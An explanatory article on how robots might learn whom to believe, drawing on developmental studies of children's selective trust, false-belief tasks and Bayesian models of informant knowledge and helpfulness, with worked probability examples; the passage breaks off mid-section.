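# How robots can learn which people to believe, and what children's selective trust contributes

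## What does it mean for a robot to trust an informant?

Selective trust means believing some people and not others, based on things like how often they have been right before. Developmental psychologists study it in young children. A few roboticists have since tried to give robots the same ability, using experiments and theories borrowed from the psychologists.

One such experiment is a hiding game. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) seated people one at a time across a table from Pepper, Softbank's humanoid robot. The person puts a sticker in one of two places and tells the robot where to look. The game comes from an experiment with preschool children, in which an adult points to one of two boxes. The robot can check the advice only by choosing a place to look, so it learns whether the person was right too late to change that choice, but it can use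 the result in the next round.

Choosing the wrong box does little harm in the sticker game, and a robot with enough time could look in both. The game stands in for cases where checking is impractical or impossible. If a visitor tells a care robot that the patient has already taken her tablets, the robot cannot easily check, but it still has to decide whether to give her another dose.

An informant is a person who tells or shows the robot something it has not checked for itself. Testimony is what the informant says or signals, including by pointing, taken as evidence about the world. Reliability is how often an informant's testimony turns out to be true. Helpfulness is the intention to give the listener a true belief, whether or not the informant succeeds.

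Using a definition from research on organisations, Vinanzi and colleagues describe trust as the willingness of one party to rely on the actions of another over whom it has no control. For a robot, this willingness is in practice a decision rule. The robot trusts an informant on some question if her testimony leads it to act as though what she said were true, and this doesn't require the robot to feel anything about her.

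### Why testimony can be false

Suppose the person points to the left box and the sticker turns out to be in the right one. She may have been guessing. In that case, her pointing carried no information, and the robot should have ignored it. But the robot shouldn't dismiss her as an informant, because she only lacked the chance to see where the sticker was hidden. If she watches it being hidden next time, she is worth asking.

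She may instead have made an honest mistake, because she saw the sticker go into the left box but didn't see someone move it. The robot should then lower its confidence in her about as much as her error rate warrants. It can also correct the cause of her mistake by telling her that the sticker moved. If the robot stopped believing anything she said, it would reject a lot of good advice.

The informant may instead have known that the sticker was in the right box and wanted the robot to look in the left one. Ignoring her is safe but wastes information, because if she always points to the wrong one of two boxes, the robot can find the sticker by looking in the other. This works less well outside the game. With ten boxes, a consistent deceiver rules out only one, and a deceiver who notices that the robot has caught on has good reason to change her policy. An intention to mislead is also more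 likely than a slip of attention to carry over to other subjects, so here the robot has grounds to be cautious about what she says on those too.

A record of hits and misses cannot settle why an informant is wrong. The robot Pepper goes through six rounds with each person before deciding for itself. Someone guessing at random between left and right would be wrong all six times about once in 64 tries (one half to the sixth power), so six misses make guessing a poor explanation. But they do not distinguish a deceiver from an honest person who confuses left and right. Both have a reliability of zero and differ only in helpfulness. To tell them apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as what the person saw or stands to gain.

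Vinanzi and colleagues claim that their robot can distinguish trickery from honest error because it considers what the informant believes as well as what she says. Estimating her beliefs is the right approach, but they instructed each informant either always to help or always to mislead, so they did not test whether the robot can recognize an honest error.

They also draw on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argues that distrust is more than the absence of trust. To distrust someone is to believe that she has taken on a commitment but cannot be relied on to meet it. If a passer-by says she has no idea where the sticker is, she has made no commitment, so the robot has no reason to rely on her or to distrust her.

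### Robots trusting people, and people trusting robots

Most research on trust and robots concerns people's trust in machines rather than robots' trust in informants. For example, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, want human trust to match what a robot can actually do, since people who trust a robot too much may get hurt. Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, criticized the field for mostly studying only the person's trust in the robot and for concentrating on the robot's reliability and performance. Patacchiola (2018), in *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, described two problems, building robots that people find trustworthy and building robots that can tell reliable informants from unreliable ones, and worked on the second.

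The best count of research on trust in robotics comes from *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026). They call a robot's trust in others "artificial trust" and a robot's estimate of how far others trust it "natural trust". From 1,916 search results for 2013 to 2023, they kept 101 papers. Fifty of these model artificial trust, and in 40 of those fifty the trusted agent is a human. Ten of the fifty also model natural trust.

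The apparent near parity between the two directions is probably misleading, because the review included only papers with a mathematical model of trust and an experiment to validate it. That excludes studies that simply ask what makes people trust a robot. The review itself describes robots' trust in people as the less explored direction.

The 40 papers also don't all deal with testimony. In 17 of them, the robot judges the person by how well she performs the shared task. In one example from the review, a robot helping somebody lay a table learns that he keeps dropping the dishes and offers to carry them itself. The robot has judged his ability without being told anything, and ability is only one of the grounds of trust that the review lists, along with benevolence and integrity. A robot deciding whether to believe an informant also has to consider benevolence, which is close to what helpfulness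 means here.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Judging whether someone is helpful means reasoning about what they believe and want. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs, wishes and intentions that may differ from one's own. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, but developmental researchers began to ask when children acquire it.

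Their standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, give the classic story. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there. A child who gives that answer has distinguished where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is.

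Four- and five-year-olds often pass, but three-year-olds typically fail by saying that Maxi will look in the drawer. Experimenters usually also ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, and even the youngest children answer reasonably well, so confusion about the story does not seem to explain the failures. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that, across countries and versions of the task, children went from doing worse than chance to better than chance during the preschool years.

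Researchers still dispute what passing the false-belief task shows. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* argues that the task also requires children to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is, and that younger children do as well as older ones on a version without that demand. Another reason for doubt is that, from about age four, children who pass the task begin to fail a control version in which Maxi watches the move and so has a true belief. These children may be following a cruder rule, something like "whoever cannot see the object does not know where it is, and whoever does not know will get it wrong". That rule gives the right answer in the original task without any notion of belief.

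Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested this rival explanation on 165 children aged four to seven. They proposed instead that the control question is so trivial that it puzzles children, who start looking for a catch. When they changed the task to remove the puzzle, the children passed both versions, including in conditions where children using the crude rule would fail. This favours the older view that four-year-olds understand belief, though it comes from researchers on one side of a continuing debate.

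The dispute matters for trust because the crude rule would let a learner discount an informant who did not see where the sticker went, but would not help against a deceiver, who did see. To understand a deceiver, the learner has to grasp that a person can believe one thing and say another in order to give someone else a false belief. The false-belief task does not test this directly, because Maxi is mistaken but is not trying to mislead anyone.

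### Developmental robotics

Developmental robotics models a robot's abilities on the way children acquire them. One aim is to build useful robots, such as one that could learn whom to believe from a handful of encounters, as children do. The other is to test theories of child development. To program a robot, researchers have to specify every step from "she was wrong before" to "I'll look in the other box", which a theory in words can leave vague.

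The aim of modelling child development sometimes conflicts with the aim of building a useful robot. Vinanzi and colleagues gave their robot a "mature" and an "immature" theory of mind, and wanted the immature version to fall for tricks as younger children do. This makes sense as a test of a theory, since a model of development has to reproduce children's failures too, but it has no engineering use because nobody would choose the immature setting for a robot they had to work with.

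If a robot picks the same boxes as five-year-olds, the theory behind its program could be true of the children. But the match is weaker evidence than it may look, because many different programs can produce the same few choices between two boxes. To show that the theory is true of children, researchers have to find a case where rival theories predict different choices and test children on it.

### Bayes' rule and a network with two nodes

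The robots in this line of work mostly reason with probabilities. Their basic tool is Bayes' rule, which defines how a learner should revise a probability when evidence comes in. The learner begins with a prior, the probability it assigns to a hypothesis before it has evidence about the particular case. It then estimates how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

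A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probability tables that say how each variable depends on those pointing to it. The variables are also called nodes. The smallest network of any use here has two, with an arrow from what the informant believes to what she says, because people's beliefs are among the causes of their statements. The robot hears the statement and reasons backwards to the belief:

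P(believes left | says left) = P(says left | believes left) × P(believes left) ÷ P(says left)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose the robot's prior is 0.3 that the informant believes the sticker is in the left box and 0.7 that she believes it is in the right one. Suppose also that she states what she believes eight times in ten and the opposite otherwise, and that she now says "left".

In 100 such rounds, she would believe "left" in 30 and say so in 24 of them. She would believe "right" in the other 70 but say "left" in 14 of them. The robot would therefore hear "left" 38 times, and she would mean it in 24 of those, or 63 per cent. Hearing "left" raises the probability that she believes it from 30 per cent to 63 per cent, so the robot should now expect her to have the left box in mind instead of the right. The table repeats the calculation for informants with other habits.

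| How often she says what she believes | Says "left" and believes it | Says "left" and believes "right" | Probability that she believes "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times in 10 | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| 5 times in 10 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| 2 times in 10 | 6 | 56 | 10% |

If an informant's words have no connection with her beliefs, the robot stays at its prior of 30 per cent. If she usually says the opposite of what she believes, her "left" is good evidence that she believes "right". The same rule leads the robot to accept, ignore or reverse what an informant says, depending only on the probability that she says what she believes.

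So far the robot has inferred only what she believes, but it needs to know where the sticker is. If she watched the hiding and nobody has touched the boxes since, her belief matches the sticker's location. Otherwise the network needs another node for the actual location, with an arrow to her belief. The table for that arrow describes how well informed she is, and the table for the arrow from her belief to her statement describes how truthful she is. Reliability depends on both, so it cannot be used to measure helpfulness. An honest person who is misinformed nine times in ten is right once in ten, and so is a well-informed person who lies nine times in ten.

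A robot can count how often a person's statements matched the sticker's position, but not how often they matched her beliefs, because it never observes a belief. To judge her honesty, it has to assume something about what she believes, for instance that a person who hid the sticker herself knows where it is. Its judgment will be only as reliable as that assumption.

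## How do young children decide whom to believe?

Like robots, children cannot see what an informant believes, yet they depend on informants to learn many things, including the names of objects, the shape of the Earth and the existence of germs. Early in life, they start checking what they are told. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) describes an experiment in which 16-month-olds heard an adult name familiar objects such as a ball. When she looked at an object and misnamed it, 94 per cent of the children said the right name, as if correcting her. They also looked longer when she correctly named an object she was facing away from, which suggests they noticed that she had no way of knowing what it was.

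Children show selective trust when a speaker's earlier error makes them less likely to believe her later, on a question they cannot answer themselves. A toddler who corrects a speaker may still trust her just as much afterwards, so most experiments have two phases. During familiarisation, children learn how accurate each informant is about things the children already know. The informants then disagree about something new, and the child picks one of their answers, a choice psychologists call endorsement.

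### Two speakers who disagree

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reported three experiments on 119 three- and four-year-olds and set the pattern for much of the later research. In the first experiment, each child watched two speakers name three familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The speakers then gave conflicting made-up names for an unfamiliar object. The researchers asked the child which speaker they would like to ask about the object and which name they thought was right. Four-year-olds chose to ask the accurate speaker and endorsed her names more often than chance, but three-year-olds did neither.

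In the second experiment, one speaker knew the names of the familiar objects and the other said she did not. Both age groups now preferred the speaker who knew. In the third experiment, children also trusted selectively when speakers gave information without words.

Three-year-olds avoided a speaker who admitted ignorance but not one who was plainly wrong. This is odd, because someone who keeps calling a ball a shoe is the worse informant. Koenig and Harris suggested that the youngest children could not make sense of her mistakes. Three-year-olds are better at recognising ignorance than false belief, and a child who lacks the idea of a false belief will struggle to explain why anyone would sincerely call a ball a shoe. This was an early form of the claim that selective trust depends on theory of mind.

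Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, tested whether three-year-olds had earlier failed to favour the accurate speaker because they lost track of which speaker was which. They studied 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds from a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York. They kept the speakers in the same seats, referred to each by the colour of her shirt and had them name four familiar objects instead of three. With these changes, the three-year-olds did favour the accurate speaker, endorsing her names 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Confusing the speakers therefore probably explains part of the earlier failure.

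### Mixed records

Hardly anyone outside the laboratory is always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each speaker was wrong. The table shows how often children endorsed the name the more accurate speaker gave.

| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

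Three-year-olds behaved as if they rejected anyone who had been wrong at least once. They favoured a speaker with a perfect record, but chose at random when both speakers had made mistakes, even if one had been right 75 per cent of the time and the other never. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected that neither of these speakers was very good at answering. If three-year-olds had instead trusted anyone who had been right at least once, they would not have favoured a speaker who was always right over one who was right 25 per cent of the time.

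A child who applied this rule strictly would soon have no one left to believe, because an informant who is right nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance of making ten statements without a mistake.

Four-year-olds succeeded in all three conditions. They may have compared how often the speakers were wrong, or they may have followed two simple rules, trusting anyone who is always right and distrusting anyone who is always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 57 children in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which one speaker was right 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, so that neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still endorsed more names from the more accurate speaker, although they showed no preference when choosing whom to ask. Three-year-olds again endorsed names at random. Four-year-olds therefore seem to keep a rough tally of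 how often each speaker is right, but the experiment only required them to distinguish three right answers out of four from one.

A child who prefers an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one may be gaining trust in the first, losing trust in the second, or both. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009) tested this with 131 three- and four-year-olds. The four-year-olds trusted an accurate speaker more than one who made only non-committal remarks, such as "Let me look at that", so they gain trust in speakers who are right as well as losing trust in those who make errors. Preschoolers still favoured the more accurate speaker when researchers tested them again several days later.

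### Age, familiarity and confidence

A speaker's accuracy can conflict with other reasons for believing them, such as age. Preschoolers usually believe an adult over another child, but Jaswal and Neely (2006) found that they believe the child instead if the child has been more reliable.

Familiarity is harder to overcome. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) gave 61 children aged three to five conflicting information from a teacher they knew and one they did not. At first, all ages preferred the familiar teacher. The children then saw one teacher misname common objects. When the familiar teacher made the mistakes, three-year-olds largely stuck with her, while older children trusted her less, especially the five-year-olds. The three-year-olds may have been as reasonable as the older children. They had months of experience with this teacher, and a few strange answers on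 one afternoon should perhaps not count for much against that.

Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested how 96 four- and five-year-olds weigh a speaker's past accuracy against her confidence. Other things being equal, the children believed a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had the better record, older children were more likely than younger ones to side with her. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which five-year-olds chose whom to ask about the contents of a box. They preferred someone who had looked inside, even if she had been wrong before, to someone with a good record who had not looked.

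Some children also consider how an informant came to be right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Einav and Robinson in which two puppets named pictures of animals. Both puppets were right every time, but one always got help from a teddy bear. The experimenters then removed the bear and showed the child a picture of a mongoose. Three-year-olds were equally likely to pick either puppet, while four- and five-year-olds preferred the one who had not needed help. Since both puppets had always been right, a tally of right and wrong answers cannot explain the older children's choice.

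Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, propose that when children don't know the subject or how accurate an informant has been, they judge her by how much she tells them. In their first study, of 225 children aged four to eleven, one speaker made empty statements such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", which had to be true. The other said things like "a dibleur is a bird", which the children could not check. Even four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the speaker who told them more, but when her claims were clearly false, the children preferred the other speaker. Preferring the more informative speaker is sensible when people speak only about what they know, but it also favours anyone who makes things up fluently.

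*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds. Across these studies, children favoured knowledgeable informants, and four-year-olds did so more than three-year-olds. When the better-informed person was less likeable, for example because she was mean, three-year-olds showed no reliable preference for her, but four- to six-year-olds still preferred her. Tong and colleagues analysed the effect of age, however, so their results don't show which of the many abilities that develop between three and four is responsible for the change.

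A related question is whether children trust robots as informants. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), 94 Italian children aged three to nine guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, after either a person or the small humanoid robot NAO had guessed first. Overall, children followed the person and the robot to a similar extent, but three-year-olds leaned towards the person and seven-year-olds towards the robot. The result does not bear on how a robot should judge people.

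### Helpers and trickers

The speakers in the naming experiments are wrong for no apparent reason, and nothing suggests that they want to mislead the child. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) made the speaker's intention explicit in *The development of distrust*, the experiment behind Pepper's sticker game. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011) describes the procedure. Ninety children aged three to five watched videos of adults playing the game. In some videos a "helper" pointed the adults to the right box, and in others a "tricker" repeatedly pointed them to the wrong one. At the end of the video, the helper or tricker told the child which box in the room to choose.

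Three-year-olds took the advice of 94 per cent of the helpers and 91 per cent of the trickers, but five-year-olds used what they had seen in the videos and distrusted the trickers in their own game.

In the experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues, four-year-olds could tell which adults in the videos were truthful and which were lying, but they still often followed the lying adults' advice. Writers who cite the experiment disagree about whether children recognise deceivers at four or only at five, depending on whether they mean telling the adults apart or acting on that knowledge. The second ability is the relevant one for a robot that has to act on advice, and by that standard selective distrust appeared at five.

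New America reports that four-year-olds trusted helpers 68 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 60 per cent. That would make the five-year-olds, who could act on the difference between helpers and trickers, less willing than four-year-olds to accept good advice. The figures make more sense as the four-year-olds' trust in helpers (68 per cent) and in trickers (60 per cent), matching the 94 and 91 per cent for three-year-olds. If so, four-year-olds had become warier of everybody without becoming much more selective. A child who ignores the advice and guesses will still pick the recommended box half the time, so these rates would also mean that many four-year-olds gave the advice little weight.

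The game requires more of a child than the naming task does. She has to predict how an adult will treat her from how he treated other people. If he is a tricker, she then has to look in the other box, because a child who merely ignores him does no better than chance.

Four-year-olds do better when a deceiver's gaze reveals the answer. Freire, Eskritt and Lee showed three- to five-year-olds a video of an actor who hid a toy in one of three cups. In one version, he claimed not to know where it was but looked towards one of the cups. In another, he named one cup and looked at a different one. Four- and five-year-olds used his gaze to find the toy, but three-year-olds did not. Four-year-olds may have managed this task but had trouble with the tricker because the actor's gaze showed them where to look, whereas the tricker's history showed only that his advice was bad.

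The tricker in the sticker game is always wrong, so the game doesn't distinguish accuracy from helpfulness. Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman later separated the two, and found that children trusted an informant less after seeing him try to trick others, even when his information led to a good outcome. The children were therefore judging his intention as well as his results. In experiments by Mascaro and Sperber (2009), the experimenter's description of someone as mean or a liar was enough to make children mistrust that person, and this tendency grew stronger between the ages of three and six.

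### Why three-year-olds keep following someone who has misled them

Three-year-olds keep following people who mislead them directly, so when they follow a tricker they have seen on video, it may not be just a failure to apply what happened to somebody else. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. On each of ten trials, the experimenter either pointed at the empty bowl or put a marker on it. Three-year-olds were more likely to keep searching under the wrong bowl when she pointed than when she used the marker.

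Jaswal and colleagues (2010) found the same contrast with speech. An adult misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow on it while they watched. At first both groups looked in the wrong place. The children who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the other place, while those she told kept believing her.

Three-year-olds can remember that a signal was wrong last time and learn to do the opposite of what it indicates, but they have trouble doing so when a person tells them something or points. Poor memory or a general inability to reverse a signal therefore doesn't explain their trouble. Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old* reports the finding as evidence that children are primed to believe what people tell them. On this account, young children assume by default that speech is true and struggle to override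 that assumption even when they can see evidence against it.

*Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice* (Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt, 2013) used a more obviously untrustworthy adviser, a puppet introduced as the Big Bad Wolf, in five studies with 212 three- and four-year-olds. Three-year-olds still did not consistently reject the Wolf's advice. They did better when they thought a mechanical cue, rather than the Wolf, was indicating the wrong box. Heyman and colleagues conclude that young children find it especially hard to go against what another person is deliberately communicating to them.

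*The pragmatic role of trust* suggests instead that children misled by an unfamiliar signal may keep trusting the person who gave it and decide that they misunderstood the signal. A child who finds nothing under the marked bowl might conclude that the marker means "not here". A pointing finger or a plain sentence is too familiar to reinterpret this way. If this is right, children who learned to avoid the arrow had not learned to distrust anyone, and the results with arrows and markers show even less scepticism about people than they seem to.

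This is consistent with the finding that three-year-olds can prefer an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one. In the naming task, two people disagree, so a general tendency to believe people cannot determine which one the child believes. In the hiding games, the child has only one informant and has to reject that person's advice. Three-year-olds may well notice in both situations that someone is unreliable, but be able to use this only when somebody else offers an alternative.

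A tendency to believe is useful if most of what a child hears is true. If adults mislead her once in twenty statements, a child who believes everything will be wrong once in twenty, with no effort spent on checking. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that children could rely on what they hear being mostly true, partly because so much of the speech they learn from occurs in games, stories and pretence. Nurmsoo and colleagues use his point to argue that children must have some way of sorting what they hear. The experiments partly support both views. Young children reject statements that conflict with what they know, but they trust a single informant very readily on questions they cannot check.

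### Informants with something to gain

A child who notices that an informant would benefit from her mistake could become wary before being misled. In *Investigating young children's spontaneous mistrust in potential deceivers*, Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018) paired five- and seven-year-olds with a partner whose interests either matched theirs or conflicted with them. At both ages, children were more likely to mistrust information from the competing partner, but many still believed the competing partner at first, even at seven.

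After the partner had misled them once, almost all the children mistrusted him, whatever his incentives. Mistrusting a competitor is sensible, but it is harder to justify mistrusting a partner who would have gained from the child's success, since his error was more likely to be honest. The children seem to have given one bad outcome more weight than anything they could have inferred from his motives.

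Most of this research comes from Western countries, so *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, a study of a community in northern Namibia, is a useful check. In earlier studies, which mostly paired a child with an adult, children began to mistrust informants with opposing interests at around age five. The Hai||om children played with other children. They too mistrusted peers whose interests opposed their own, but they did not deceive them. In theory the two abilities should develop together, since expecting a lie and telling one both involve thinking about how to give someone a false belief. The Hai||om children may still have been able to deceive and chosen not to.

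In practice, this matters most when strangers try to lead children away. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) staged such encounters with three- to six-year-olds in China. A stranger gave each child either accurate or inaccurate information, and the researchers recorded whether the child went with the stranger and how long the child hesitated. Accuracy made more difference at five and six than at three and four. This greater sensitivity to accuracy would count as progress in a naming game, but it can be dangerous with a stranger, because someone who wants to lure a child away has every reason to give accurate information.

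### Does theory of mind drive selective trust?

In the sticker game, Vanderbilt and colleagues found a correlation of .339 between children's theory-of-mind scores and their selective trust. Theory-of-mind scores therefore account for about 11 per cent of the variation in selective trust (.339 squared). With a sample of 90, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about .14 and .51. Both abilities also improve steeply between the ages of three and five, so some of the correlation would appear even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

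Pasquini and colleagues looked for the same link in their naming task. They showed children a crayon box that turned out to contain birthday candles, and asked what someone who had not looked inside would think was in it. After controlling for age, they found that scores on this false-belief task did not predict selective trust. Even the eighteen children who got every false-belief question wrong preferred the accurate speaker on average. When one speaker was always right and the other always wrong, these children scored an average of 7 out of 10, where guessing would give 5.

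The lack of a correlation in Pasquini and colleagues' study is weaker evidence, because their analysis included about 40 children. A sample of that size would miss a true correlation of .339, the one found in the sticker game, roughly four times in ten.

*Social-cognitive processes in preschoolers' selective trust* (Lucas, Lewis and colleagues, 2013), a larger naming study with 144 Turkish, Chinese and English preschoolers, did find that selective trust was linked to false-belief understanding. It was not linked to executive function, the set of skills that includes holding back a first response and switching between rules. The Turkish children were the most selective. Turkish grammar requires speakers to mark whether they witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly, and Lucas and colleagues suggest that this makes children more alert to where information comes from. That explanation is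 tentative because the three groups differ in many ways besides grammar.

Brosseau-Liard, Penney and Poulin-Dubois (2015) found that children with better theory of mind were more inclined to learn words from an accurate speaker but no more inclined to learn them from a physically strong one. This difference would be harder to explain if theory-of-mind scores reflected only general maturity or attention to the task.

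Evidence on the other side comes from a game whose rules rewarded the child's partner for either helping or tricking the child. Preschoolers trusted partners more when the rules encouraged cooperation. Children with better executive function responded more appropriately under both sets of rules, but theory of mind was unrelated to how well children used the rules. This fits the idea that children struggle with deceivers partly because they find it hard to resist believing what they are told.

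Correlations like these are a fairly indirect test. A better test is whether children consider why someone made a mistake, since a child who only tracks how often people are right would ignore the reasons. Nurmsoo and colleagues compare such a child to an adult who ignores the chimes of an inaccurate clock without wondering what is wrong with it. Hermes (2018) draws a similar contrast between two explanations, that children infer someone is generally knowledgeable or that they rely on something less sophisticated.

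The results depend on the task. In one naming experiment, a speaker made repeated mistakes while wearing a blindfold and then took it off. Three- and four-year-olds understood that the blindfold had caused her errors, but they still held them against her.

In another game, the child had to identify a toy in a tunnel, for example by saying whether a teddy bear was brown or white. A partner who could only feel the toy could not know its colour. Children who had seen a partner make mistakes for this reason were more willing to believe him later than children who had seen a partner look at the toy and still get it wrong.

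Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009), in *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, found the same with 97 children aged three to five. A puppet wrongly described the contents of three boxes that each contained a toy cat, including one that looked like a cereal box. Some children saw a puppet that had not looked inside and described what the packaging suggested, while others saw one that had looked. When the puppet later described a box it had looked into, children were more likely to believe it if it had made its earlier mistakes without looking.

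Nurmsoo and colleagues offer two explanations for the children's harshness towards the blindfolded speaker. A wrong word stays with a child much longer than a wrong guess about a box, so children may benefit from being strict when learning words. Keeping track of two speakers may also leave children less able to think about why one of them was wrong. Either way, preschoolers can reason about the causes of error but do not always do so.

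*Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, by Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, gives further evidence that young children really do reason about other people's minds. They matched people's actions and superficial cues so that these could not give the answer away, and four- and five-year-olds still worked out from people's behavior who knew something. In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) fit a formal model to many of these experiments. In their analysis, older and younger children differ in how they reason about informants' intentions but hardly at all in how they reason about informants' knowledge.

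Most of this evidence indicates that children do not need to understand false beliefs to prefer someone who has been right to someone who has been wrong. Understanding other minds probably does help them excuse an honest mistake or see through a deceiver. It is less certain that this understanding causes the improvement between ages three and five, because almost all the studies compare children who already differ in theory of mind.

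Training studies can test causation by improving some children's theory of mind and checking whether their trust changes. *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) applies this method to encounters with strangers, where misplaced trust is most dangerous. Its first study included 121 children. The improvement it reports is better evidence that theory of mind plays a causal role than another correlation would be. However, a child could learn to refuse every stranger without getting better at telling a helper from a tricker.

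## What calculation could explain children's choices?

When a speaker calls a ball a shoe, a child can tell that he is wrong but not why, and the reason should affect how she interprets what he says next. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) turns this problem into a calculation. The learner in the model uses what an informant says to infer two hidden traits: whether the informant knows the answer and whether the informant wants to help. If the learner doesn't know the answer, it infers the answer at the same time.

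The model has five variables:

- *s* is the true state of the world, such as the right name for an object or the box with the sticker in it.
- *k* is the informant's knowledge, 1 if she knows the answer and 0 if she does not.
- *h* is her helpfulness, 1 if she is trying to help and −1 if she is trying to mislead.
- *b* is what she believes the answer to be.
- *ℓ* is the label she gives, by naming an object or pointing to a box.

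Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of answer, knowledge and helpfulness:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The learner works out the right-hand side for every combination and scales the results so that they add up to one. To find how likely a label is, it has to allow for every belief the informant might hold:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s), summed over all beliefs b

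An informant who knows the answer always has the right belief. One who does not know picks a belief at random, so with four possible answers she has each belief a quarter of the time. A helpful informant then chooses the label most likely to make the learner share her belief, and an unhelpful one chooses a label likely to prevent it. Her choice depends on what the learner will conclude from the label, which in turn depends on how the learner expects her to choose. Shafto and colleagues solve for both numerically, and the result is that helpful informants usually say what they believe and unhelpful ones usually say something else.

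Priors represent what the learner already knows. If a child knows that the object is a ball, *s* is fixed, so she can learn only about the speaker from the label. If the object is new to her, she has to use what she has learned about the speaker to judge the label.

### Three wrong answers

Suppose that in each of three rounds, a sticker was hidden in one of two boxes and an informant pointed to the wrong one. The learner does not know whether the informant saw where the sticker went. At the start, the learner gave her a 0.6 probability of knowing and a 0.6 probability of being helpful, the values that Shafto and colleagues found fit four-year-olds best. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that both traits stay the same from round to round. We also assume that a helpful informant always says what she believes and an unhelpful one never does, a simplification Eaves and Shafto used in later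 work.

An informant who knows and helps has a prior of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, but she would never be wrong, so the first error rules her out. An informant who knows and misleads has a prior of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and would be wrong every time. An informant who does not know has a prior of 0.4. Her intentions make no difference, because someone who guesses a box and then points to the other one is still guessing. Her chance of being wrong three times in a row is 1 in 8, and multiplying her prior by that chance gives 0.4 ÷ 8, or 0.05.

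Dividing 0.24 and 0.05 by their sum gives an 83 per cent probability that the informant is deceptive and a 17 per cent probability that she is ignorant. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for questions with four possible answers. A guesser gets these wrong three times in four, so three errors are less surprising.

| Informant | Before any answers | After three errors, two options | After three errors, four options |
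|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and helps | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows and misleads | 24% | 83% | 59% |
| Does not know | 40% | 17% | 41% |

Now she points to the left-hand box. If she is ignorant, the sticker is equally likely to be in either box, and if she is deceptive, it is in the right-hand one. Using the probabilities in the table, the chance that it is in the right-hand box is 0.83 plus half of 0.17, or about 91 per cent. The learner should therefore go against her advice, although it isn't sure that she is deceiving it.

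In the model, an ignorant informant picks an answer at random, so the model cannot represent someone like Maxi, who is honest, confident and wrong. If an honest person mixed up left and right and was wrong ten times in a row, the calculation would put the probability of deception at 99.8 per cent. Adding a type of informant who is honest but always mistaken would only partly solve this, because even a long record of answers would not change the prior odds between that type and a deceiver.

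### Fitting the model to four-year-olds

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four findings on four-year-olds. The first came from Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, in which speakers differed in accuracy. Like the children's choices of whom to ask, the model's predictions strongly favour a speaker who is always right over one who is always wrong, but show little or no preference between one who is right 75 per cent of the time and one who is right 25 per cent.

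The second was the experiment with a familiar teacher. The model starts with a prior probability of 0.95 that the teacher is knowledgeable and 0.95 that she is helpful. It switches to the stranger if the teacher makes mistakes and the stranger does not.

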